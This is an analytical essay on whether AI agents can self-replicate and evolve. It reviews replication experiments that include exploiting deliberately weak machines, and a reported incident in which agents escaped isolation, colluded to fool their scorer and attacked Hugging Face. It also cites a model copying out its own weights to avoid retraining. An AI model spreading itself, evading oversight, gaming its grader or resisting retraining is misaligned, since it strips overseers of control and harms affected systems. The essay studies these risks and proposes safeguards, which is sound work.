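In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) told 32 AI systems to replicate themselves on a second machine. Each system consisted of a published language model and a program that let it run commands. A trial succeeded if a separate copy of the model and program was running at the end and responded to a greeting. Each system had ten trials, and 11 of the 32 succeeded at least once. The best two each succeeded seven times, and one with about 14 billion weights, small enough to run on a personal computer, succeeded three times.

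Seven successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate between about 40 and 90 per cent. Pan and colleagues also spared the systems a difficult part of the problem by supplying the login details for a service that provided the second machine. The systems did not have to break into anything or find the money to rent a machine.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that success in its controlled self-replication tests rose from about 5 per cent to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) cites this result and adds that the institute saw no spontaneous attempts. The paper also describes RepliBench, a set of tests that scores each stage of replication separately. Separate scores can make a system look closer to replication than it is. A system that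 passed each of four stages 60 per cent of the time would complete all four only 13 per cent of the time.

Air and colleagues, who work with the research organisation Palisade, tested the whole sequence, including the break-in. The target machine ran a web application with one deliberate weakness and no further defences. They counted a run as successful if the copied model was running on its new machine and answering requests.

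| Model that made the copy | Model it copied | Runs it did not refuse | Successful runs among these |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 48 of 59 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Itself | 47 of 124 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Itself | 31 of 31 | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 36 of 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 36 of 40 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 of 50 | 0% |
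| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 36 of 82 | 33% |

The increase from 6 to 81 per cent took nine months. But the Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so instead of reproducing, they installed a Qwen model, which anyone can download. Claude Opus 4.6 was very good at making these copies, but it could not pass that skill on. Its "offspring" were Qwen models, which succeeded only 19 per cent of the time when they tried to make copies of their own.

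The Qwen models did produce true copies of themselves, and those copies made more copies. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B started on a machine in Canada and spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Each target had a different weakness, and nobody intervened after the first prompt. The researchers had prepared the three targets and arranged for each copy to find the next target. The demonstration shows that such a chain is possible, but not that it is reliable. If each step had a one in three chance of success, only about 4 per cent of attempts would complete all three.

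Each copy in the chain passed on the original prompt along with the weights, so the copies inherited the instruction to spread and could follow it without any wish to survive. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who works on AI adoption at a business school, describing the system as "a worm with a planner attached". That seems a fair description because the system, unlike an ordinary worm, can change its approach when it reaches an unfamiliar machine.

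The copies also differed slightly in how they set up their files and startup scripts, and some downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead of from the parent machine. These differences might affect how well a copy reproduces, but three generations are far too few for selection to have a visible effect.

Air and colleagues conclude that current systems may lack a lasting motivation to replicate. They cite an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus copied out its own weights in 35 to 80 per cent of trials after training on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests, compared with 0.5 per cent in the control condition. However, an ecosystem scenario would need only one person to instruct a model to replicate, and Air and colleagues expect criminals and state-backed groups to have reasons to do so.

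### Small models that inherit notes

On 12 October 2026 Anthropic, which develops Claude, published experiments on whether small models could spread across cheap household devices. According to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, models with fewer than 30 billion weights could carry out the individual steps but struggled to complete the whole sequence. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it in simplified tests from which Anthropic had removed some security steps. Anthropic estimated that small models would be able to replicate autonomously by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate.

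Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* describes an experiment on heredity in which copies of Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion weights, read notes left by their predecessors. By the fifth generation, their success rate had risen from 45 to 84 per cent. This improvement did not require changes to the weights. Passing on notes in this way is the Lamarckian inheritance that Szathmáry's institute predicted for evolvable AI, and the reported result does not depend on selection.

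Inherited notes could raise *R* above 1, the threshold for growth. If *R* rose in proportion to the success rate, it would be multiplied by 84 ÷ 45 ≈ 1.87, which would take it from 0.6 to 1.12. But most lines would not last long enough to benefit. If the improvement came in even steps, one escape would leave an average of only 0.37 copies in the fifth generation, so at least 63 per cent of lines would have died out by then, while the rest would be growing.

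Mediafax's *Inteligența artificială ar putea ajunge să se copieze singură* reports that Anthropic ran a single model of 26 billion weights across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. In a separate test on a virtual network, one model spread another to all eight available machines in four out of five trials. As in the Palisade experiments with Claude, the model copied a different model rather than itself.

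A model spread over 15 boxes is also fragile. If it needs all of them and each has a 1 per cent chance per day of being unplugged, the model has a 14 per cent chance per day of stopping and will last about a week on average. To stay above the threshold, it would have to capture more than 15 further boxes in that week. Spare boxes would make it less likely to stop, but it would then have to capture even more boxes to reproduce.

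Outside experts disagreed about how alarming this was. Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) quotes Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who found the work interesting but saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, was troubled by the idea of a worm that could improvise. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University said it was reasonable to consider the possibility, but that nobody yet knows how likely it is.

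The Indian Express' *AI could ‘self-replicate’ and hijack internet, warns Anthropic* quotes the company's forecast of agents running on all types of hardware, "including some that aren’t under human control", which Anthropic said went beyond its experiments. Anthropic's end-of-year estimate is extrapolated from ability in tests. Martin's criticism applies most strongly to that estimate, because a model that can copy itself can still have an *R* well below 1 against defended machines.

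### Hardware, money, size and detection

In the view of Air and colleagues, the main obstacle in the real world is probably finding machines that are reachable, vulnerable and powerful enough. Their models needed specialised processors, and only a small share of servers on the internet have them. A rough calculation shows how much this matters:

*R* = machines tried per copy × share that are suitable × success rate on suitable machines

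Suppose a copy tries one machine an hour and runs for ten days before someone removes it. Air and colleagues cite ten days as the median time companies take to detect an intrusion. The copy tries 240 machines, and if it succeeds on a third of the suitable ones, *R* is 80 times the share of machines that are suitable. The population grows if more than one machine in 80 is suitable. If defenders remove each copy after a day, more than one in eight must be suitable. A program that could reject unsuitable machines quickly would try more machines, so its population could grow with a smaller suitable share.

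Nobody has measured the success rate against ordinary company networks. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, the security expert Jamieson O'Reilly compared many of the test environments to "soft jelly" and expected a much less frightening result in a company with even moderate monitoring. Air and colleagues acknowledge that their targets lacked the firewalls and intrusion detection that a real business would have.

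Large AI models take longer to copy, and the copying is easier to notice. The largest Qwen model tested takes up about 119 gigabytes. Sending it would take about 2.6 hours on a connection that uploads 100 megabits a second, and 13 hours on one that uploads 20. The Slammer worm, by comparison, fitted into a few hundred bytes. A large transfer followed by heavy processor use stands out on a home network, though less so in a company that moves AI models around every day.

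Money limits how much AI agents can multiply if they pay for their own computing. A processor that can run Qwen3.6-27B costs $1 to $2 an hour to rent, or about $720 to $1,440 a month. An agent that earned less than this could not keep itself running, and the number of copies could grow only if the average copy earned more than it spent. Agents that run on stolen computing power avoid this cost. One research group built a worm that runs public language models on the machines it infects, so each new infection costs the attacker nothing and no AI company can cut off the service. Gizmodo reports that the worm infected half of a test network in about five days.

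That is extremely slow for a worm. Slammer spread too fast for defenders to react, and slower spread gives them more time, but only a limited amount. Anthropic expected an early AI replicator to take roughly a day to double, and at that rate one copy would become about 1,000 in ten days. If the owner of the first infected machine took the median time to discover it, about 1,000 copies would exist by then, and the owner would have found one of them.

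An agent can avoid the problem of size by copying itself without its model. *Personality self-replicators* points out that agents built with open-source software such as OpenClaw are defined by a few text files and send their requests to a language model that runs elsewhere, so they can reproduce by copying only the files. Such an agent depends on outside resources, much as the 45-instruction parasite in Tierra depended on its neighbours' copying routine, and the company that runs the model can close the agent's account. But text files are tiny, and they carry heritable variation much better than machine code does, because a language model can edit them without breaking them and the edits pass to the next copy.

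Selection would probably favour small replicators whenever computing power was scarce. On the blog alexwasburne, a theoretical biologist cites the ecologist David Tilman's rule that when species compete for one limiting resource, the species that can keep reproducing on the least of it wins. The biologist applies this rule to companies' AI tools and expects them to become smaller and more specialised. Among programs competing for space on hacked devices, the same rule would favour models that are just capable enough to spread. Such programs would resemble the rabies virus in Müller and colleagues' example more than the superhuman deceivers that some writers fear.

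### The Hugging Face incident as a test case

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is worth checking against the conditions for evolution because it involved a large population of agents acting without permission. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, examined what the agents did. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate through a shared software store, where they left more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Many of the agents had received hacking exercises that, by mistake, could not be solved, and they were looking for a way to fool the program that scored them.

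This account shows little sign of copying. OpenAI's experiments launched tens of thousands of agents, and the message board grew as some of them discovered it and as OpenAI launched more batches on 10 and 11 July. Many runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and activity had dropped sharply by the end of the next day. The number of agents therefore rose and fell with OpenAI's own runs. Agents that were very active on the board did not produce more agents, so the agents' *R* appears to have been close to zero.

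Something like inheritance did take place. About ten hours after one agent founded the board, another with the same task arrived and took a similar name. The founder gave it a dossier of research on cheating, and it became the founder's designated successor. It then handed out hundreds of assignments, and other agents delegated parts of the work in turn. The successor acquired what its predecessor had learned, as the small models in Anthropic's tests did, but OpenAI had launched the successor independently of the founder.

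Selection could have acted on the methods that agents shared. The agents proposed several ways to fool the scorer, and hundreds of agents adopted some of them. A method that 100 agents adopt leaves more copies than one that they all ignore, even if every agent stops running the next day. Human inventions spread in the same way. The agents both devised the methods and decided which to pursue, so if this counts as evolution, they directed it, and it lasted less than a week.

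Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would give the others information. Among organisms, such a sacrifice usually needs an explanation, because it reduces the number of offspring the individual leaves. These agents did not reproduce, so their cooperation is no evidence either way about whether a reproducing population would remain cooperative, which Hendrycks doubts.

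The incident is strong evidence that agents can escape human control together. It also had most of the parts of an evolving population, but it lacked the central one, reproduction, because the agents could not start new runs. If they had been able to, every new agent would have inherited the notes on the board, and agents whose notes led to more launches would have had more successors.

### Five properties of an evolvable system

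For their evolvability risk assessment, Rana and Singh name five properties that would reveal a "functional evolutionary loop". The table compares the examples already described on each property. Its last column is hypothetical because no agent is known to have established a lasting population outside a test.

| Property | Ordinary worm | Coding agent that improves itself | Escaped agent |
|---|---|---|---|
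| Creates copies by itself | Yes | No: the researchers' software starts each new version | Possibly: some models have done so against weak targets |
| Passes on changes | Hardly: it copies its code but has few changes to pass on | Yes: its tools, prompts and code | Yes, if it copies its notes and files |
| Has a way to vary | At most it disguises its code | Yes: it rewrites itself | Yes: it can rewrite its prompts, notes and tools |
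| Faces selection | Yes: defenders remove some copies and miss others | Yes: a benchmark decides which versions continue | Yes: some copies survive longer and spread more |
| Can act on the outside world | Yes: through the network | Little: it runs in a sealed environment | Yes: through the network and any accounts it obtains |

The worm and the coding agent each have three of the five properties, and each has the two that the other lacks. An assessor who counted the properties would rate them as equally evolvable and might miss that someone could combine them. The self-replicating Qwen models are an early step toward such a combination, although they did not rewrite themselves between generations.

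The table also shows a weakness in Rana and Singh's list, which counts benchmarks, market performance, survival and evasion all as selection pressures. That makes sense for deciding whether a system evolves, but it does not separate breeding from an ecosystem, which was the distinction they wanted to make measurable. An assessor would also need to ask whether anybody could change the selection pressure or stop the copying. With a benchmark, the researchers can quickly do both.

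### Lineage records and release thresholds

Rana and Singh want regulators to ask, "Can this system become a lineage?" They would require developers of powerful agents to keep lineage records covering each agent's prompts, memory, tools, reward models and deployment settings, as well as any merged models and adapters (small sets of extra weights that modify a model).

Such records would be useful even if no AI system ever escaped. A developer with a record of descent could check whether agents with the same fault share an ancestor that had it and, if so, withdraw all of that ancestor's descendants. Many of the family trees on Hugging Face now depend on what uploaders choose to declare. A record would also have to include memory that changes while an agent is running. Rana and Singh mention Continual Harness, in which an agent revises its own prompt, skills and memory during a single run.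 A record of such an agent made only at release would soon be out of date.

They also propose conditions for releasing an agent. It must not acquire cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision. It must run in a sealed environment, with independent logs of its riskier actions, and pass shutdown tests in situations unlike those it trained on. Every variant must carry a digital signature that its developer can revoke.

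Most of these conditions would keep *R* at or near zero for agents whose developers and hosts cooperate. They would do much less to contain an agent that has already escaped. Revoking a signature stops a program only on machines that check signatures, and a hacked TV box will run whatever is on it. The rules also can't stop a criminal from downloading a public model and removing its safety training. Every model that copied itself in the Palisade tests is available for anyone to download.

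The conditions are also written as prohibitions, although Rana and Singh call for measurable thresholds. The growth threshold could provide one. Evaluators could release an agent in a closed network with realistic defences, count how many lasting copies each copy makes, and require the average to stay far below 1. They would have to repeat the test as models improved. They would also have to let the agent pass on its notes for several generations, because Anthropic's small models nearly doubled their success rate that way, and a test of only the first generation would have missed the increase.

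Two leading developers have given self-replication less weight in their release decisions. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic's safety policy once treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards. The 2024 version reduced it to a checkpoint, and the 2026 version dropped it from the thresholds for those safeguards. OpenAI moved self-replication from its tracked risks to a research category, where it no longer delays a release.

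## How far the long-run course of such evolution can be predicted

A complete record of an agent's ancestors would not show what its descendants will become. Logic, historical accident and the limits of testing all restrict what people can predict about self-modifying software, but each still allows some kinds of forecast.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem about properties of a program's behaviour, meaning what the program outputs for each input. He proved that if some programs have such a property and others lack it, no method can correctly determine for every possible program whether it has the property.

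The theorem follows from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no method can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop. If a checker could do this, someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of the result, so the checker would be wrong about that program.

Suppose a different checker could determine whether any given program ever sends the word "copy". Someone could then use it to find out whether a program P stops, by writing a new program that runs P with its output switched off and then sends "copy". The new program sends the word only if P stops, so checking it would settle whether P stops. Turing showed that no method can do this for every P, so the checker cannot exist. Much the same argument works for any other property of behaviour.

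The theorem rules out only a single method that works for all programs, so it may still be possible to know what a particular self-modifying program will do. People can prove things about individual programs, especially ones designed to be checked. In 2009, for example, researchers in Australia completed a proof that the code of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, meets its specification. Developers can also let a checker answer "don't know" and refuse to run any program that gets this answer.

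The theorem still applies to self-modifying programs, because an ordinary program can imitate one by treating the changing code as data. But self-modification makes checking harder in practice, since a proof about the current code may not hold after the code changes. One remedy is to prove something about a part that never changes. For example, if a fixed outer program passes on only messages to one address, every later version of the program inside it can send messages only to that address. The proof doesn't predict what those versions will be like, and it holds only while they cannot modify the outer program, which Lenat found hard to ensure with Eurisko.

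Abramsky and colleagues connect Turing's result to a broader problem. They argue that conventional mathematics and logic deal in timeless results, whereas a creative process keeps generating new structures and never reaches a final result. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone could calculate where such a process ends up, but a weaker reason to doubt that people can know anything about it. An operating system also runs without a final result, and people can still prove that it never does certain things.

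Lack of time is often a greater obstacle to prediction than logical impossibility. A real computer has finite memory, so in principle someone could list every state it can reach, but even 1,000 bits of memory have about 10^301 possible states. The quickest way to find out what a program will have become after a trillion steps may be to run it for a trillion steps. Its operators could run a duplicate ahead of the original as a forecast, but the duplicate would need the same inputs, which for an agent on the internet include messages that nobody has written yet.

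### Replaying life's tape

In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould explored the role of accidents in evolution by imagining the history of life rewound to the seas of about 500 million years ago and run again. He expected any replay to take a radically different path. *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (Blount, 2011) explains that Gould drew this conclusion from the fossils of the Burgess Shale, which have a far greater range of body plans than living animals do. If different body plans had survived, their descendants would have looked very different from modern animals.

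Simon Conway Morris, one of the palaeontologists who re-examined those fossils, came to the opposite view, arguing that "the evolutionary routes are many, but the destinations are limited". His evidence is convergence, in which separate lineages arrive at similar solutions. For example, he writes in *Evolution* (2010) that the rotating motor that drives the whip-like tails of many microbes evolved independently in bacteria and in archaea, another group of single-celled organisms.

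Part of the disagreement comes from two meanings of the word "contingency". *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* distinguishes an unlikely event that nobody could expect from an event that depends on an earlier one and is quite likely once that has happened. People can sometimes forecast the second kind if they notice the earlier event in time.

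*Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* explains that such dependence arises when a mutation helps only in the presence of certain others. If every mutation had the same effect whatever came before it, the order of mutations would not matter. Changes to software often depend on each other in this way. For example, a change that helps an agent search its notes is useless to an agent that keeps no notes.

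### Twelve populations of bacteria

In February 1988, Richard Lenski, who later led the Avida study of complex features, began an experiment that resembles replaying the history of life on a small scale. He started twelve populations from the same strain of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* and kept frozen samples as they evolved. The bacteria lived on a limited supply of glucose in a liquid that also contained citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot use for food when oxygen is present.

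One population eventually evolved the ability to eat citrate. According to National Geographic's *A New Step In Evolution*, Blount found no citrate-eaters in the frozen samples from the first 31,000 generations. They made up 0.5 per cent of the population at generation 31,500 and 19 per cent within another thousand generations. Shortly after generation 33,000, stronger citrate-eaters became the majority and the population grew several-fold.

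In *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008) tested whether the ability to eat citrate needed a single, extremely rare mutation, which could have happened in any population at any time, or depended on earlier mutations that this population happened to have. They revived bacteria from different points in the population's history and let them evolve again. If one rare mutation was enough, early and late samples should have been equally likely to produce citrate-eaters.

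Blount found no cells that could eat citrate among 8.4 trillion cells of the original strain, or among 9 trillion cells descended from samples of the first 15,000 generations. Later samples produced them significantly more often, although still very rarely. Earlier mutations had therefore made the ability easier to evolve. The final step duplicated a stretch of DNA, which put an unused gene for importing citrate under the control of a switch that works when oxygen is present.

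Thirty years after the experiment began, only one of the twelve populations had evolved the ability to eat citrate. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, put the key mutation into bacteria from earlier generations and found that it would have helped even the original strain slightly. But other mutations helped more, and bacteria that carried those would have crowded out the early citrate-eaters. A helpful mutation can therefore fail to spread for thousands of generations because better ones outcompete it.

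The result also depended on how the bacteria were selected. When other microbiologists selected *E. coli* directly for growth on citrate, they obtained citrate-eaters much sooner, through equivalent genetic changes. A biologist in 1988 might have noticed the uneaten citrate and guessed that some population would eventually use it, but no one could have predicted which population or when.

Timing is hard to predict even for someone who knows the average rate. Suppose a change arises at a constant rate, once every 100 days on average. It has a 5 per cent chance of arising within about 5 days and a 5 per cent chance of taking more than about 300. If the same change can arise independently in 100 populations, each at that rate, the first case will come after about one day on average. An observer could then safely predict that the change will happen somewhere soon, but not in which population.

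### Which results repeat

Biologists can measure how much an outcome depends on evolutionary history. They take several ancestors with different histories, start several populations from each, and let them evolve in the same new environment. They attribute differences between populations with the same ancestor to chance, differences between groups with different ancestors to history, and the change in the overall average to adaptation.

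Suppose two ancestral programs score 10 and 30 on a task. After many generations, the populations descended from the first program average 60 and those descended from the second average 62, with each population within two points of its group's average. Adaptation has raised the overall average from 20 to 61, and the gap due to history has shrunk from 20 points to 2. If the ancestors were 100 and 200 instructions long and their descendants average 110 and 190, the gap in length has shrunk only from 100 instructions to 80, so history still affects the programs' length much more than their performance.

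In 2004 Daniel Wagenaar and Christoph Adami made such measurements in Avida. Their populations adapted quickly to new environments, but their histories still affected how well they did. History mattered less when the new environment was very different from the old one. Populations also quickly lost abilities that the new environment did not reward.

Several experiments and surveys suggest that traits repeat more often than the genetic changes behind them. *Digital Red Queen*'s warriors came to behave alike while their code stayed different. *Genotypic but not phenotypic historical contingency revealed by viral experimental evolution* also reports that viruses' ancestry influenced their genes but not the traits they ended up with. Sometimes the same genes change too. *Towards a unified framework to study causality in Earth–life systems* describes how stickleback fish that moved into streams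 with few predators have repeatedly lost their armour plates through mutations in the same genes. Orgogozo (2015), in *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century*, concludes that individual mutations are unpredictable but some predictability can emerge at higher levels over long periods.

These examples do not show that most of evolution repeats itself. Biologists are more likely to notice and publish a striking resemblance than a failure to converge, and sticklebacks start with nearly the same genes and live in nearly identical streams. *Ecology drives the degree of convergence in the gene expression* (2026) suggests that a better question is whether people can predict the circumstances in which evolution will repeat itself.

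In digital organisms, the results most likely to repeat are responses to strong, steady pressure that many small changes could satisfy, such as the parasites in Tierra. Abilities that require a particular series of steps repeat less reliably. Fewer than half of the Avida populations evolved the most complex operation even when all nine rewards were available, although every population started with the same program and followed the same rules. The hardest details to predict are when a result will appear, which lineage will reach it first and the exact code that will produce it.

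According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry expect imperfect control to select for escape, whatever form the escape takes. This is their main warning, and it is the more reliable kind of forecast. Their suggestion that evolvable AI may emerge soon is less reliable. In their reply to Boudry, Müller and colleagues write that any speculation about timing calls for "restrained confidence", because AI development is opaque and feedback could speed it up. This caution applies as much to their own expectation as to Boudry's doubts.

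### What a clean test record proves

Developers can forecast what a system will do next week without a theory of evolution, by testing it and assuming that it will keep behaving the same way. Müller and colleagues object that such tests can miss rare catastrophic failures, and a short calculation shows how large the gap can be.

Suppose a system passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)^3,000. The highest rate that the record leaves reasonably plausible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, is the one that would produce a clean record only 5 per cent of the time:

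(1 − *p*)^3,000 = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.001

The system could therefore still fail once in 1,000 uses. This is an upper limit, and the true rate could be zero. The limit is about 3 divided by the number of tests, so lowering it to one failure in a million would take about 3 million tests.

Blount tested 8.4 trillion ancestral cells, which by the same rule puts the rate at which citrate-eaters arose below about one in 2.8 trillion. AI agents cost much more to test than bacteria. Zhang and colleagues paid about $350 for 60 coding tasks. At that price, 3,000 tests would cost $17,500 and 3 million would cost $17.5 million. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that rising computing costs and the pace of development are putting pressure on the researchers who evaluate advanced models, just as the models' abilities become harder to measure.

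The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that testers recognise every failure. Three thousand versions of one question may reveal little more than one. A system that behaves differently under test, as the organisms in Avida evolved to do, can pass every test and still fail often in use.

A clean test record is weaker evidence of reliability when a system has selected for it. Suppose a self-improving system produces 1,000 variants, each of which fails once in 1,000 uses, and keeps only those that pass 3,000 tests. About 50 will pass by luck, and they will fail in later use just as often as the 950 that the system discarded. A developer who sees only the survivors might think that the tests had removed the fault.

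If a system changes after testing, its old record may no longer apply. Imagine that each update has a 1 in 1,000 chance of introducing a fault that makes the system fail at one task in ten. After 100 updates, the chance that at least one such fault is present is

1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 0.095

The average failure rate from these faults alone is then about 0.0095, more than nine times the limit from the original tests. Those tests are still good evidence about the version they were run on, but nobody uses that version any more.

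Testing every new version would restore the limit, but at the rate Hendrycks gives, a thousand modifications an hour, this would take 3 million tests an hour. Developers could instead examine a random sample of updates. If 3,000 updates all proved harmless, then probably at most about one in 1,000 such updates would do harm. But this estimate holds only while the process that writes the updates stays the same, and some self-improving systems rewrite that process too.

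### A formal definition of open-endedness

A process that keeps producing new kinds of things will eventually produce some that no earlier test covered. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) formally defines such a process. A system produces a series of artifacts, such as aircraft designs, programs or successive versions of an AI agent. An observer studies the artifacts up to time *t* and uses them to predict the one that will appear at a later time *T*. The size of the prediction error is *ℓ*(*t*, *T*), and its average is E.

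The system is *novel* if, for any *t* and any later *T*, some still later artifact is harder to predict:

E[*ℓ*(*t*, *T*′)] > E[*ℓ*(*t*, *T*)] for some *T*′ > *T*

It is *learnable* if watching for longer always improves the prediction of a given artifact:

E[*ℓ*(*t*′, *T*)] < E[*ℓ*(*t*, *T*)] whenever *t* < *t*′ < *T*

Hughes and colleagues call a system open-ended if what it produces is both novel and learnable to an observer. A television that shows random noise is not open-ended, because once an observer has learned the statistics of the noise, later pictures are no harder to predict than earlier ones. Repeatedly switching the television to arbitrary new kinds of noise restores the novelty, but the system is then no longer learnable, because an observer cannot use past channels to predict the next one.

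Under this definition, whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a system that designs aircraft. A mouse might find every design new but could never learn from any of them, while a student of aerospace engineering would find them both new and learnable. A superintelligent alien might find none of them new. Human memory is also limited, so a superhuman AI might still find a system open-ended after people could no longer follow it. Hughes and colleagues therefore want human observers to take priority when safety is at stake.

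A system can also be open-ended for only a limited time. AdA, an agent that Google DeepMind trained on a vast range of tasks in a simulated world, kept acquiring new abilities for about a month before the novelty began to level off. Weng and colleagues also describe their group-evolving agents as open-ended, but the agents work to improve their scores on a fixed benchmark. Once the agents have solved every task, their scores can no longer surprise anyone, although their designs might.

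The definition also covers processes that never invent anything, such as a number that goes up or down by one at random every second. The best forecast of its future value is its present value, and the average squared error of that forecast equals the number of seconds ahead. The error therefore keeps growing for forecasts further into the future, and for any given moment it shrinks as the observer watches for longer, so the number satisfies both conditions. Hughes and colleagues leave it to the observer to choose an error measure that captures what is interesting, and they could reply that nobody should choose squared error here.

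The example still shows what people can predict about an open-ended system. Someone who can tolerate a squared error of 25 has to check the number every 25 seconds. If the number changed ten times as fast, they would have to check every 2.5 seconds. A learnable system remains predictable over a short period to people who keep watching it, but that period shrinks as the system speeds up.

### Creativity and control

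A system's evolution would be easier to predict if designers restricted what it could become, but the restrictions might also prevent the inventions they wanted from it. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, call this a fundamental tension between creativity and control. They illustrate it with two societies that want to develop the same technology. One lets scientists study anything and share everything, so it may also discover and spread new weapons. In the other, a central agency decides what scientists work on and what they may share, which could badly slow progress.

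They attribute the difficulty to three sets of aims that can differ from one another. The designers have an ideal objective, such as beneficial intelligence. They then build in explicit incentives, which in an open-ended search are often only a guess about what will eventually lead to that objective. The agents that emerge may also have incentives of their own. For example, biological evolution rewarded survival and reproduction, yet it produced people who use birth control and spend their lives on mathematics or music. Someone who knew only what evolution rewarded would have had little chance of predicting this.

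Ecoffet and colleagues regard some of this divergence as good, since much of what people value has come from pursuing ends other than reproduction. Similar divergence in an AI system is less clearly good, because nobody can be sure in advance that people will share its new ends. Ecoffet and colleagues also leave open whether open-ended searches have regular patterns, or "attractors", that would let designers predict their results in broad terms, because they consider the evidence on Gould's question too mixed to settle this.

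*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) takes up the argument and adds that guidance may work at one stage but become ineffective later, so people have to keep revising it. For example, OpenAI's barriers between the agents that attacked Hugging Face failed once the agents found a way round them. The paper also argues that an open-ended system's values can change during its lifetime and emerge from interactions between its parts, so developers cannot simply write them down as an objective at the start.

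Control and creativity conflict less when designers can limit one thing and leave another free. If the randomly changing number had to stay between 0 and 100, both its forecast error and its novelty would level off. But the rules of Go tightly restrict players' moves without making the games repetitive. Similarly, designers could let an AI system for designing proteins propose any molecule but give it no internet access. This is harder with a general agent, because its usefulness often depends on the same access that makes it dangerous.

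The risk assessment that Rana and Singh propose avoids some of the forecasting problem, because assessors can look for a working evolutionary loop without knowing where it would lead.

### Whether a known goal makes evolution predictable

Directed self-modification seems easier to predict than blind evolution because its changes serve a goal. If a system keeps its goal through every rewrite and is good at achieving it, people who know the goal can predict roughly where the system will end up, though they may not be able to predict how it will get there. Hughes and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, which beat the best human players of Go and made moves that professionals would have considered unlikely. Spectators could reasonably expect it to win, but they could not have predicted all its moves unless they could play as well as it did.

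Coding agents show some of the same pattern. One could have predicted that both of the self-improvement methods that Weng and colleagues compared would raise scores on SWE-bench, but not that one would finish about 14 points ahead of the other. The better method came within a point of the best comparable system designed by people, which scored 71.8 per cent, but on Polyglot it beat the best human-designed system by 36 points. The systems used different language models, so it is hard to tell how much of either result came from their designs.

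Directed changes may also be more repeatable than random ones, as the resemblance between sibling models on Hugging Face suggests. AI agents built on similar language models might make similar changes to themselves. Some steps, such as obtaining more computing power, are useful for almost any goal, so people could expect them without knowing the goal in detail.

Intelligent variation also removes some of the limits that make blind evolution predictable. Random mutations rarely produce an ability that requires several changes at once, so biologists can rule out many sudden leaps. An agent that understands what the changes are for can make them all at once. Bacteria in one experiment took 31,500 generations to evolve the ability to eat citrate. An agent could find a comparable ability in an afternoon, giving its developers far less warning.

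The path such evolution takes matters because much of the harm can happen along the way. OpenAI knew how it scored its agents' hacking exercises, but it could not have predicted from that alone that hundreds of agents would break into Hugging Face.
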